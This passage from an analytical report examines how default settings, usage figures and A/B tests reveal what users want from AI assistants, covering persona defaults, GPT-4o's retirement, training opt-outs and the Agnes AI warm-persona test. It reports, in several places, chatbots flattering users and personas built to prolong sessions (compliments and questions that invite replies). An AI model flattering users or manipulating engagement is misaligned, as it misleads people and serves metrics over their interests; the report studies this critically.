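The 37.5% found among consistent choosers can be extended to everyone only if being swayed by a default is unrelated to what a person prefers. Goldin and Reck describe two ways this condition could fail. First, susceptibility to defaults may be correlated with education or experience, which may also be correlated with preferences. Confident software users, for instance, may be more likely both to open a settings menu and to want terse answers. Second, people may make the effort to switch only when they care enough, so that consistent choosers are the ones with strong feelings. If people who dislike effusive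 replies dislike them strongly, while people who like warmth like it only mildly, those who prefer neutral replies will switch more often and the 37.5% will be too low.

The share of consistent choosers who prefer warmth could be lower than the share of all users who do, by enough to hide a majority. Consistent choosers who prefer warmth make up 12% of all users, and users swayed by the default make up 68%. If more than 56% of the swayed users mildly prefer warmth, then most users overall prefer it (12% plus 56% of 68% is just over half), even though a clear majority of consistent choosers prefer the opposite.

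Goldin and Reck studied pension enrolment at the same company as Madrian and Shea, using a somewhat different sample. In their sample, 49.1% of employees enrolled when they had to sign up and 85.9% when enrolment was automatic. These rates imply that 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and that 77.7% of these consistent employees preferred to enrol. The estimate for all employees depends on how much one assumes.

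| What Goldin and Reck assume | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three assumptions, with contrarians allowed | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four assumptions | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and consistent choosers are at least as keen on enrolling as the rest | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and consistent choosers are exactly as keen as the rest | 77.7% |
| All four, and they are exactly as keen as swayed employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
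| All four, and among similar employees only strength of preference decides whom the default sways | 69.2% |

The 35% in the top row assumes that contrarians are as common as the data permit. In that case, all of the 14.1% who opted out of automatic enrolment would have joined had it been left to them. Random assignment implies that the same share of the other group were contrarians who signed up unprompted. Subtracting that 14.1% from the 49.1% who signed up leaves 35%.

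Goldin and Reck doubt the simple estimate of 77.7% because, in groups where more employees chose consistently, the consistent choosers were also keener to enrol. Pay accounted for much of this pattern. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher-paid group was also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The employees swayed by the default were therefore mainly low-paid, and low-paid employees were less keen on the plan. Adjusting for such differences lowers the estimate to 75.0%.

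The 69.2% comes from a model in which similar employees all find switching equally burdensome, and those with little to gain or lose keep the default. The model implies that only 56% of employees swayed by the default preferred to enrol.

All three single-figure estimates suggest that a comfortable majority of employees prefer to enrol, which is reassuring about the pension plan. But each narrows a range to a single number by assuming something about employees whose behaviour fits either preference. The persona team would rely more on such an assumption, because its default sways 68% of users, compared with 37% of employees at the company. The team also may not know users' pay, age or education, so it would have less data to adjust with, though it could use how often they open the assistant and what they use it for.

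### Choosing the default with the fewest opt-outs

In 2003, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed, as a rule of thumb, choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. The rule is attractive for a software company, which can count opt-outs without surveying users. In the persona experiment, 20% opted out of the warm default and 12% opted out of the neutral one, so by this rule neutral is the better default.

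When there are only two options, the rule amounts to a majority vote among consistent choosers. Warm has fewer opt-outs exactly when 1 − *Y*(1) is less than *Y*(0). By the formula for consistent choosers, that is exactly when more than half of them prefer warm.

The rule is odd because it counts only the preferences of consistent choosers, who get the persona they want under either default. For them, the default only determines who has to spend a minute in the settings menu. Swayed users' preferences don't count, although the default determines which persona they get. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, object to the rule on these grounds and warn that it may do badly when the people who never switch are numerous and want something different from the people who do.

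In the persona example, suppose that switching takes every user the same amount of real effort, *c*. Making neutral the default spares 20 users in every 100 that effort and imposes it on 12, a net saving of 8*c*. Making warm the default instead changes the persona of 68 users. If warmth would make those users better off by an average of more than 8*c*/68, or only about an eighth of the effort of switching, then warm is the better default and the rule leads to the wrong choice.

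Even so, the rule has done well in studies of pensions. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, modelled default contribution rates under several explanations of why people keep them, including effort, procrastination and inattention. They concluded that employees lose little under the rule, even when another default would be better.

*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) gives a mathematical reason why, when switching costs are small, the best default contribution rate is the one that the most people keep. The people who stay with a default of, say, 6% are those whose ideal rate is close to it. Suppose that the harm from having the wrong rate grows with the square of its distance from the ideal. Someone at the edge of the group who stay is indifferent to switching, so that person's loss equals the switching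 cost, and everyone nearer the default loses less. Because switching costs are small, the group covers a narrow range in which ideal rates are spread roughly evenly, and the average loss is one-third of the switching cost. Wherever the default is set, each person who stays avoids the whole switching cost and loses a third of it on average, so the total benefit is greatest when the most people stay.

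By the same reasoning, the rule reverses if people act as though switching were more than three times as much trouble as it is. They then put up with defaults further from their ideal, and on average keeping the default is worse for them than the trouble of switching would be. A company would then do better to choose the default with the highest opt-out rate.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to a choice between warm and neutral, because there are no nearby options. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that the rule can still serve people well with two options if switching is easy enough, and the threefold limit no longer applies. (If some people find switching harder than others, their opt-outs must count for more.) When switching is easy, hardly anyone keeps an option they don't prefer, so nearly everybody is a consistent chooser and a majority vote of consistent choosers includes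 nearly everybody.

To check how close a real case comes to this ideal, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell suggest dividing the share of people who choose an option when it isn't the default by the share who have it when it is. A ratio near 1 means that most people who keep the option want it. The ratio is 49.1/85.9, or 0.57, for enrolment in the pension plan. For the warm persona it is 12/80, or 0.15, which is too low for the team to rely on the result.

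The rule can fail for other reasons, even on a smooth scale. In one simulation, people who wanted higher contributions also found it much harder to switch. Counting opt-outs equally gave too much weight to people who switched easily, and the resulting default never achieved 95% of the possible benefit. Weighting people in proportion to how hard they found switching raised this to over 99% whenever more than about half of people opted out. An AI company that counted opt-outs equally would likewise give too much weight to users who find it easy to change settings.

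The rule also works poorly when people's ideals cluster around two points and switching is difficult enough to keep most of them on the default. In some of these simulations, even the weighted version achieved only 75% to 80% of the possible benefit, because opt-outs were lowest when the default fell between the two clusters. The same problem could arise with ChatGPT's adjustable warmth. If some users want an effusive assistant and others a curt one, a default in between may suit almost nobody but not annoy either group enough to make them change it.

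So far the switching cost has mostly stood for real effort. Goldin and Reck point out that people may act as if switching were costly when they simply haven't noticed the setting or are biased towards the status quo. The right policy depends on how much of the apparent cost is real. If most of it is real, the company should generally keep opt-outs low, and forcing everyone to choose is the worst policy. If almost none of it is real, forcing everyone to choose is best, because people get what they want and lose almost nothing by choosing. For one company's pension plan, the best policy changed when about 8% of the apparent cost was real, or roughly $160 for the median employee.

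Opt-out data can't show how much of the apparent effort of switching is real, because people who avoid the effort and people who never notice the option both stay with the default. For a persona, inattention is probably common and switching takes little effort, so the real share may be small. That is an argument for asking people to choose a persona when they sign up.

### Whether the assumptions hold for a persona

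Random assignment is the easiest of the four to secure, since an AI company can pick each new user's default at random. Most existing figures don't come from random assignment. Claude's memory, for example, has opposite defaults for individuals and businesses, which differ in many other ways, so the difference between their rates would not isolate the effect of the default. Madrian and Shea's comparison wasn't random either, but Goldin and Reck confirmed that its two groups of employees looked alike.

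Even when users are assigned a default at random, the results can be biased if some of them later leave. Suppose that of 100 people given a warm assistant, 10 quit the product because they dislike the tone, 20 switch to neutral and 70 keep the warm tone. If the team counted only current users, the share keeping the warm tone would be 70/90, or 78%, instead of 70%. To avoid this bias, the team has to count everyone who started, including those who left.

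Whether preferences are stable is harder to judge, because people may take a default as advice. In their reanalysis of pensions, Goldin and Reck dismiss this worry because employees who weren't automatically enrolled did not move towards the default contribution rate. But Madrian and Shea found that such employees did move towards the default fund. People may have their own ideas about how much they can afford to save but far fewer about which fund to hold. Choosing among seven chatbot personalities is probably more like choosing a fund.

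*Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) found in the laboratory that people were more willing to accept a default when the interests of whoever set it were closer to their own. They also followed defaults more often than equally informative explicit advice.

Users who take the default as a recommendation are less of a problem in a randomised experiment than outside one. In the experiment, the default is chosen by chance, so it contains no information about which persona suits the user. Someone who follows it as a recommendation would have followed the opposite one just as readily, so the formula is right to count them among the swayed users. Outside an experiment, the company may have tested its personas and learned something about which suits users. A user might then reasonably want whichever persona the company recommends, and would have no preference between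 warm and neutral that stayed the same under both defaults.

Living with a persona might also change what people like. If users come to like a warm persona after six months with it, the two groups in the experiment will have different preferences by the time the team counts them, and some of the 68% will have come to want whichever default they were given. An early count would avoid this, but many people would not yet have found the menu.

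Distrust of a company could lead some users to reject whatever default it sets. In a representative survey, Altmann and colleagues found that consumers commonly think companies set defaults strategically. A customer who assumes that a preset option must be good for the company might refuse to share data when sharing is the default, but agree to share it when it isn't. This is more plausible for data settings than for personas, though some users may see a friendly default persona as a trick to keep them talking.

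Contrarians pull the estimate for consistent choosers towards 50%, because the formula counts half of them as consistently warm and half as consistently neutral. The true figure in the persona experiment would then be 37.5% or lower, and the limits for the whole population would widen from 12–80% to 0–92%. The team can look for contrarians by comparing the two defaults within groups such as new and experienced users. If making warmth the default lowered the share of any group who had it, some of that group must be contrarians. Goldin and Reck found no such group among the employees, but the test can miss contrarians wherever swayed people outnumber them.

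Users who ask for bluntness in the chat instead of changing the setting cause a different kind of error. They have acted on a clear preference, but they look as if the default swayed them. The limits of 12% and 80% still hold, because they assume nothing about what swayed users prefer. But the 37.5% figure becomes less representative, because it leaves these users out.

The assumption that consistent choosers get what they prefer is probably the weakest for AI. It fails whenever people make the same mistake under both defaults. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who overvalue the present. Some would take a smaller payment now over a larger one later, whichever was the default, and then wish they had waited. The formula would count them as preferring the smaller payment, because comparing defaults exposes only mistakes that the default causes.

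Flattery could work the same way. Someone who would turn on a flattering persona, and would also keep it if it were the default, chooses consistently. But if it leads her to send out work that isn't ready, she may be consistently wrong about what serves her. A misleading label has a similar effect, since a user who thinks a setting labeled "Candid" will be rude will avoid it under every default.

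Goldin and Reck faced this problem in the pension data. Among the youngest and lowest-paid employees, most consistent choosers preferred not to enrol. They might have been short-sighted, or they might have expected to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions. The second explanation fits well. Groups whose consistent choosers more often preferred to enrol were also much more likely to be at the company two years later, and the correlation was very strong. An AI company would need a similar outside check, such as whether users who consistently choose warmth also make better decisions with it, or are still glad to have it months later.

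### If swayed users have no preference to find

All of this assumes that each of the 68% prefers one persona and that the default hides that preference. Goldin and Reck mention an opposing view, which they trace to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, that people whose choices depend on the frame have no preference that ought to count. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell also allow that people may construct their judgements to fit the context, in which case a "true" preference is an "analytic fiction".

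On this view, there is no need to extend the 37.5% to the whole population. The full finding is that 12% of users want warmth, 20% want neutral, and 68% have no preference that holds when the default changes. Averaging the two groups in the experiment would obscure this by counting the swayed users as evenly split, which would put support for warmth at 46%, halfway between 12% and 80%. Goldin and Reck raise the same problem with referendums in which the wording sways some voters. Giving each wording to half the voters pulls the result towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority.

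This view would also justify the rule of picking the default with the fewest opt-outs. If the swayed users are equally well off with either persona, only the effort of the consistent choosers matters, and neutral is the right default because fewer of them have to switch.

But being swayed is poor evidence of having no preference, since inattention can hide even a strong one. Many of the employees who kept the exact 401(k) defaults through the first month changed them later, so they evidently had preferences or formed them, but anyone counting in the first month would have classed them as having none. The persona team might find the same if it repeated its count a year later, and Fischhoff's view would be wrong about anyone who had left the 68% by then.

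## Usage figures from AI settings, model menus and data opt-outs

AI companies could already run the persona team's experiment on their own users, but they publish single percentages instead. These usually come from one default, and sometimes from an audience in which most people had no choice. The figures can still help narrow down what users want, but only if we know who could switch, what users got if they did nothing, and how hard switching was.

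### GPT-4o and the 0.1%

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it ChatGPT's default model for all logged-in users, and removed GPT-4o, the previous default. According to *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI wanted to simplify the menu for 700 million weekly users, the vast majority of whom only used the default. After users protested, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the menu for all paid users on August 12. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss" and said people's attachment to the model had surprised him.

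Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In January 2026, OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired the model on February 13.

Most of the people in that percentage's denominator could not have chosen GPT-4o without buying a subscription. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had the model menu when OpenAI made the announcement. A free user who preferred GPT-4o but didn't subscribe was therefore counted the same way as someone who had never heard of it.

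The share among paying users can only be estimated. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published two weeks after the retirement, reported more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the 0.1% was a share of weekly users, about 900,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, or 1.5% of the 59 million who paid.

OpenAI may instead have meant 0.1% of the people who use ChatGPT on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez assumed this and estimated 100 million daily users, which gives about 100,000 people. But OpenAI counts 900 million weekly users, each of whom opens ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so the daily average would be at least 129 million. On that basis, at least 129,000 people chose GPT-4o, or 0.2% of those who paid.

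Between 0.2% and 1.5% of paying users therefore probably chose GPT-4o on a given day. Because OpenAI rounded its figure to 0.1%, either end of that range could be off by up to half. The share would be higher among subscribers who opened ChatGPT that day, since some of the 59 million didn't.

GPT-4o was no longer the default, so this figure measures uptake, which sets a minimum for how many people preferred it but no maximum. Subscribers could switch easily, and the protest had told many of them that the old model was back, so inattention probably kept fewer of its fans from switching than it would with an obscure setting. But the daily count would still miss most of the people who used GPT-4o only at weekends to work on a novel, and anyone who cancelled their subscription in August.

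From October 2025, OpenAI sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even when the user had picked GPT-4o or a similar model. Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o used it for emotional conversations, so the change may have given them less reason to pick it.

A user quoted by Nairametrics (2026) called the 0.1% "hilariously pathetic" and insisted that OpenAI knew how many people still loved the model. The figure and the user could both be right, because the 0.1% covers only people who chose GPT-4o that day, while the user was talking about everyone who loved it, including those who couldn't choose it.

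The percentage also doesn't measure how much people cared. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the hosts of a live podcast with Altman received thousands of messages about GPT-4o, and that some users were trying to build their own versions through OpenAI's API, the service that lets programmers use its models directly. For people willing to go to that much trouble, the benefit of GPT-4o clearly far outweighed the effort of opening a menu. Each of them counts the same in the percentage as someone who found GPT-5.2 very slightly better.

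Suppose that retiring GPT-4o freed OpenAI's staff to improve the default slightly for everyone else. If one user in a thousand lost the model, the retirement would do more harm than good only if each of them lost more than about a thousand times what each other user gained. A ratio that large would be absurd for most product changes, but it is less absurd when someone loses what felt like a companion and others might barely notice the improvement.

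The protest showed that some people felt strongly, but not how many, or whether the model was good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills, but that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. OpenAI also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mention GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*.

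OpenAI gave other reasons besides the 0.1% figure for retiring GPT-4o. It said it had restored the model partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to a newer one. By January it had improved the newer models' personality and support for creative work and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, and it acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating. These are sensible reasons to stop maintaining a product, even one that its remaining users love. The 0.1% figure supports the claim that few people would lose a model they used every day, but it's poor evidence that few people liked it.

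The same caution applies to OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that it would retire two more models, o3 and GPT-4.5, citing "limited usage". Only paying users could reach them by then, and only through the model settings, where few people will use a model however good it is.

OpenAI changed the default again that month, to GPT-5.5 Instant, and let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The share of users who switched back to the older model would be a fairer measure than the 0.1%, if OpenAI counted only people who had the option and knew about it.

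### Reasoning models before and after automatic routing

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT subscribers who wanted one had to pick it from a menu with names such as o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 came with a router that automatically sent some questions to a reasoning model. Altman then reported that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, took this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o.

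For Plus users, the earlier 7% measures uptake, so at least that many wanted a reasoning model on a given day. It is weak evidence of what the other 93% wanted. Willison called the menu notoriously bad and thought it had left many people on a year-old default. thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes a commentator who had met a surprising number of people "stuck on GPT-4o" because the confusing model names didn't make clear which models were better. If so, the 7% mostly measured how many users understood the menu. The figure for free users is even harder to interpret because they had much less access to reasoning models.

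The 24% doesn't measure demand either, because it combines people who selected GPT-5 Thinking with people whose questions the router sent to a reasoning model without asking them. Altman's percentages are consistent with two explanations. If the router was good at spotting hard questions, most of the people who would benefit from a reasoning model hadn't been choosing one from the old menu. If it wasn't, up to 17 in every 100 Plus users were waiting longer for answers they would rather have had quickly.

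They were also very early. Willison quoted them on August 10, three days after the launch, when many people were presumably trying out the new model. Two days later OpenAI listed a limit of 3,000 reasoning messages a week for Plus users and let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Altman predicted that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Because Auto was the default, heavy use of it would be weak evidence that users wanted it.

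Four months later, on December 11, 2025, OpenAI reversed the default for people on the Free and Go plans. It stopped routing their questions to reasoning models, "to maximize choice", and told them to select Thinking from a menu when they wanted it. The announcement didn't include a figure for how many did. If the share using reasoning fell back to 1%, that would suggest that most of the 7% had come from the router, though it wouldn't show whether those people were better off without reasoning. A share that stayed close to 7% would be good evidence that free users had tried reasoning and wanted to keep it.

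Thinking time also has a default. In September 2025 OpenAI gave Plus users a choice between Standard and Extended thinking time, and moved the default from Extended to the shorter Standard. In January 2026 it shortened Standard further because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". OpenAI attributes such adjustments to ongoing experiments. These could be much better evidence of what users want than a count of who keeps Standard, but OpenAI doesn't describe them. It also shortened Extended by mistake and didn't fix this until February 4, more than three weeks later. In the meantime, people who had chosen longer thinking got less than they had asked for, but anyone counting users of each setting would still have taken them for satisfied Extended users.

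### Tone, custom instructions and memory

AI companies do not appear to publish how many users change a persona preset or write custom instructions, the standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every chat. Effort and access would both affect how many users write custom instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* lists the feature on all plans, so any calculation of the share of users who write them should at least include free users. OpenAI already publishes breakdowns of ChatGPT messages by type, country and group of users, and could do the same for settings.

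The nearest substitute is a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026). Of the roughly 1,360 who used chatbots at least weekly, 74.8% said they didn't change the tone settings. The other 25.2% said they did or weren't sure.

The true share is probably lower. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to join studies, and 89% of their sample rated their own digital skills as good or very good. They also asked whether people *typically* adjust the tone when they use a chatbot, so someone who picked Friendly a year ago and never changed it might answer no, while someone who types "be blunt" into every chat might answer yes.

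Even an exact figure would be little evidence about any particular persona, because the respondents used different chatbots with different defaults. It would be a rough minimum for how many regular users want something other than their chatbot's defaults.

Usage figures for memory would need similar care. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's memory is on unless the user turns it off. A count of accounts with memory on would therefore mostly include people who had never changed the setting. Some others would have kept memory on because OpenAI required it for Pulse, its daily personalised briefing, and for the year-end summary it offered in December 2025.

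### Opting out of AI training

The best large-scale evidence on opting out of AI training comes from websites. EU law lets developers copy web content they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Most sites that opt out do so in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. But many owners don't write this file themselves, because the company that hosts their site or online shop generates it for them.

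*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) tried to separate site owners' decisions from vendors'. In October 2026, Lawenda visited the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites recorded by Common Crawl, whose archive is the main source of web data for training AI. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out of AI training. Lawenda compared their files with vendors' templates, then checked help pages and archived copies to find out which vendors opted sites out by default.

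| Vendor and sites | Opt-out setting | Sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | On by default | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | On by default | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare, all five countries | Owner must switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, all five countries | Owner must switch it on | 0.19% |

A country's high opt-out rate can reflect one company's default rather than national opinion. Czech sites opted out of AI training more than five times as often as German ones (3.82% against 0.70%), but most of the Czech opt-outs came from Shoptet's template. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. In Lawenda's statistical model, the platforms that sites use account for about 90% of the difference between the two countries.

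If the same owners had faced both kinds of default, the share who wanted to opt out could be anywhere from about 2% to 95%, a range too wide to be much use. Even that range is unreliable because the owners were different, and a Polish shopkeeper on IdoSell may have quite different views about AI from a German blogger on Squarespace.

Shoptet's figures are harder to interpret than IdoSell's. About 1% of its shops explicitly allow every use of their content, and the remaining third or more have no instruction about AI. Some owners may have cleared the setting, or the default may never have reached those shops. The default was also new when Lawenda counted. On 23 of 25 sampled shops, the line appeared between archived copies from August and September 2026, so owners had had only weeks to notice it, much like the employees in their first months on a 401(k) default.

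Cloudflare's uptake is probably understated, because its ready-made file blocks Common Crawl's crawler, and sites that switch it on tend to disappear from the Common Crawl list that Lawenda used. Lawenda checked this with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 sites that responded, 47 used Cloudflare's file, but only one of those 47 was among the 2,010 sites on Common Crawl's list. The rate among all responding sites was therefore about twelve times the rate among listed sites. Even twelve times Cloudflare's highest figure would be only about 25%, so the gap between the two kinds of default would probably remain, but it would be much smaller than the table suggests.

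Other errors bias the results in the same direction. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, which is close to active choice, but it applies those blocks in its network, so they do not appear in the files Lawenda collected. Lawenda also identified platforms by their robots.txt files, so shop owners who replaced IdoSell's file were not counted as IdoSell customers. Those owners had made the most deliberate choices, and leaving them out may have inflated the 95%.

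Of the 131 German sites that ranked among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out. Low uptake among small sites could have causes other than indifference. Large sites are more likely to have staff who know that the option exists, though they may also have more to lose when an AI company copies their content. Lawenda points out that owners of small sites might want AI search tools to find them.

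Chatbot users face a similar decision about whether to allow training on their conversations. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes how Anthropic reversed its default. It had previously used Claude conversations for training only if users enabled this, but under the policy that took effect in September 2025, it could use them unless users turned the setting off. Anthropic could compare the share of users who allowed training before and after the change. By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, the two figures would set a minimum and a maximum for the share who wanted to allow it. The comparison would be imperfect, because the change also came with an email to users and a pop-up that they had to answer.

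Users can't express every preference about data through the switch. After someone opts out, Anthropic may still process conversations that it flags for safety review or that the user sends as feedback. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a study of six leading US developers. All six used people's chats to improve their models, and only some let consumers opt out.

Sometimes someone other than the user chooses the setting, as Shoptet did for its shopkeepers. Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's have been able to turn off training and memory for the teenager's account. If a parent does this, counting the account as an opt-out would record the parent's preference rather than the teenager's.

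### Opting out without using the switch

People who dislike how an assistant behaves have other ways to deal with it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. The posts and comments were written by 54,014 people in the second half of 2025. The researchers searched for words connected with flattery and excessive agreement, then read the discussions to see what people did about it.

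Some users told ChatGPT to play a harsher character or gave it blunt orders. Others tested it by suggesting bad business ideas or pretending to be a different person. Several took the same question to Claude or Gemini, which criticised what ChatGPT had praised. A count of changed settings could miss all of these users.

Noshin and colleagues can't show how common this is, because people who post about flattery on Reddit are hardly typical users and the researchers describe their keyword counts as estimates. They also found that some people wanted the affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation. The study does show that people who kept the default can hold opposite and sometimes strong views.

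Switching to a rival is harder to count. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude because ChatGPT flatters them disappears from OpenAI's figures, while someone who uses Claude only for honest criticism still counts as an ordinary ChatGPT user. A company could detect some of this switching by checking which tasks disappear from people's chats after a persona change, but it would have to guess where users took those tasks.

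### Off switches that are hidden or missing

Some companies make AI features hard to avoid. For *Imposing AI* (2025), Beignon, Thibault and Maudet gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 apps and programs over four months, starting in September 2024. X users had to go through five steps to stop the company from using their data for AI training. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the list of conversations, and users couldn't remove it.

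The five steps on X make switching harder, so a user who stays with the default might still object to it quite strongly. The share of users who keep Snapchat's assistant is no evidence of what they prefer.

Figures for how many people use an AI feature can instead overstate how many want it. WhatsApp's search bar, which people had used to find contacts and old conversations, began to lead to Meta's AI assistant as well. Beignon and colleagues suggest that people may click on prominent features like this out of curiosity or by mistake. If Meta counted those clicks as uptake, its figure could exceed the number of people who wanted the assistant.

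Beignon and colleagues, who object to the spread of generative AI on environmental grounds, looked for examples of companies pushing it. They didn't try to collect a representative sample, so they give no percentages. Their screenshots are good evidence that these designs existed, but not of how many apps use them or how many people would turn the features off if they could.

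## A/B tests of AI personas

Usage figures compare people who differ in many ways besides the setting they use. If ChatGPT users who pick the Friendly personality send more messages than everyone else, that may only be because talkative people are more likely to pick it. An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning personas at random.

Suppose a team randomly assigns half of its new users a warm default persona and the other half a neutral one, then counts the messages each user sends. Because assignment is random, the difference between the two groups' averages estimates how many more messages users would send, on average, if they all started with the warm persona than if they all started with the neutral one.

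When a company runs an A/B test to compare how many messages users send to two AI personas, it measures the effect of a default on a metric it picked. Users in the test don't choose between the personas, and many won't know that there is another one. The company can treat the result as a preference only if it assumes that people send more messages to an assistant they like better.

If users can switch, the default also has a smaller effect than the persona itself. In the earlier example, 80% of the warm-default group and 12% of the other group ended up with the warm persona, so the default changed the persona of 68 users in every 100. If the warm-default group sent an average of one more message a day per user, those 68 must have averaged about 1.5 more each, assuming the default didn't affect anyone else.

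### Warm and neutral assistants at Agnes AI

Agnes AI, a Singapore company, has a chatbot that answers questions and makes images, videos, slide decks and reports. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 9,586 of its newly registered users over 18 days in December 2025. One of the paper's five authors works for the company behind Agnes. The test randomly assigned 4,865 users to a warm persona and 4,721 to a neutral one, with no changes during the test. The two personas ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions.

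The warm persona had instructions to acknowledge the user's feelings before answering, say "we", and ask how the user felt the conversation was going. The neutral persona had instructions to give the answer first, use few words, and avoid emotional mirroring.

People with the warm persona had 24.2% more chat rounds (a user's message and the reply). They also started 8.1% more sessions, spent 10.6% more time and generated 12.3% more files. The effects on people's first sessions depended on what they asked for in their opening message, which they wrote before seeing either persona.

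| Opening message | Users | Change in chat rounds | Change in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task, such as making an image | 3,960 | +0.7% (not significant) | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Socialising | 3,248 | +16.0% | +2.8% (not significant) |
| Seeking knowledge | 1,884 | +15.9% | +18.7% |

People who came to socialise talked more without producing significantly more, and those who came with a task showed no significant change in either.

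These figures are less certain than Li and colleagues' margins of error suggest. Their margins for counts assume that the variance of a count equals its mean, but the variance of chat rounds was about 160 times the mean because a few people chatted far more than the rest. When they checked the overall result with ordinary regression, which doesn't make that assumption, they found 2.3 extra rounds per user. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 4.0 rounds, or 7% to 41%. The 18.7% gain for the knowledge seekers' files could be due to chance, since the spread in the data implies a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. The first-session gains in chat rounds are borderline by the same calculation.

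The number of chat rounds is also a poor measure of preference. The warm persona could have produced more rounds even if people liked both personas equally, because asking how the user feels about the conversation invites another message, while giving the answer first may make one unnecessary. Time spent has a similar flaw, since the warm persona's instructions called for longer, more elaborate sentences, which take longer to read.

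Files are closer to what many people came for, but someone who makes four images may have wanted all four or may have disliked the first three. Li and colleagues found no increase in repeated files for the same recorded goal, which is some evidence against the second explanation. They acknowledge that neither files nor recorded goals show that users got what they wanted.

Return visits are the best of these measures, because a person who comes back has chosen Agnes over doing something else. The warm persona raised the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six, though the later estimates are imprecise. After the first session, visits to socialise rose by 49.4%, but the share of users who made any such visit rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so much of the increase came from people returning more often.

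This is moderate evidence that some people, particularly those looking for company, liked the warm persona better than they would have liked the neutral one. It provides little evidence about the people who came with tasks, and nobody in the test could compare the two personas.

### How people can use an assistant more and benefit less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that online platforms can misjudge their users' wishes even when they sincerely want to please them. Their example is a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably refill it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

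In their model, two parts of a person decide whether to continue. After each item, such as a post or video, impulse carries the person on to the next with probability *p*. Otherwise, the person stops to consider whether to stay. The probability that they still want more after each item is *q*. Each item they want is worth *v*, and every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing but still cost *W*. For someone who visits, this gives

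expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the person wants, and the second covers the rest, when they would rather have left. The model describes feeds of posts and videos, but it can be applied loosely to an assistant by treating each exchange as an item. The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

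| Assistant | *q* | *p* | Exchanges per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to leave | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |

If an A/B test showed sessions growing from five exchanges to nine, the team couldn't tell from that alone whether the new persona was much better or much worse for users. A persona that ended every reply with a compliment and a question might well lengthen sessions.

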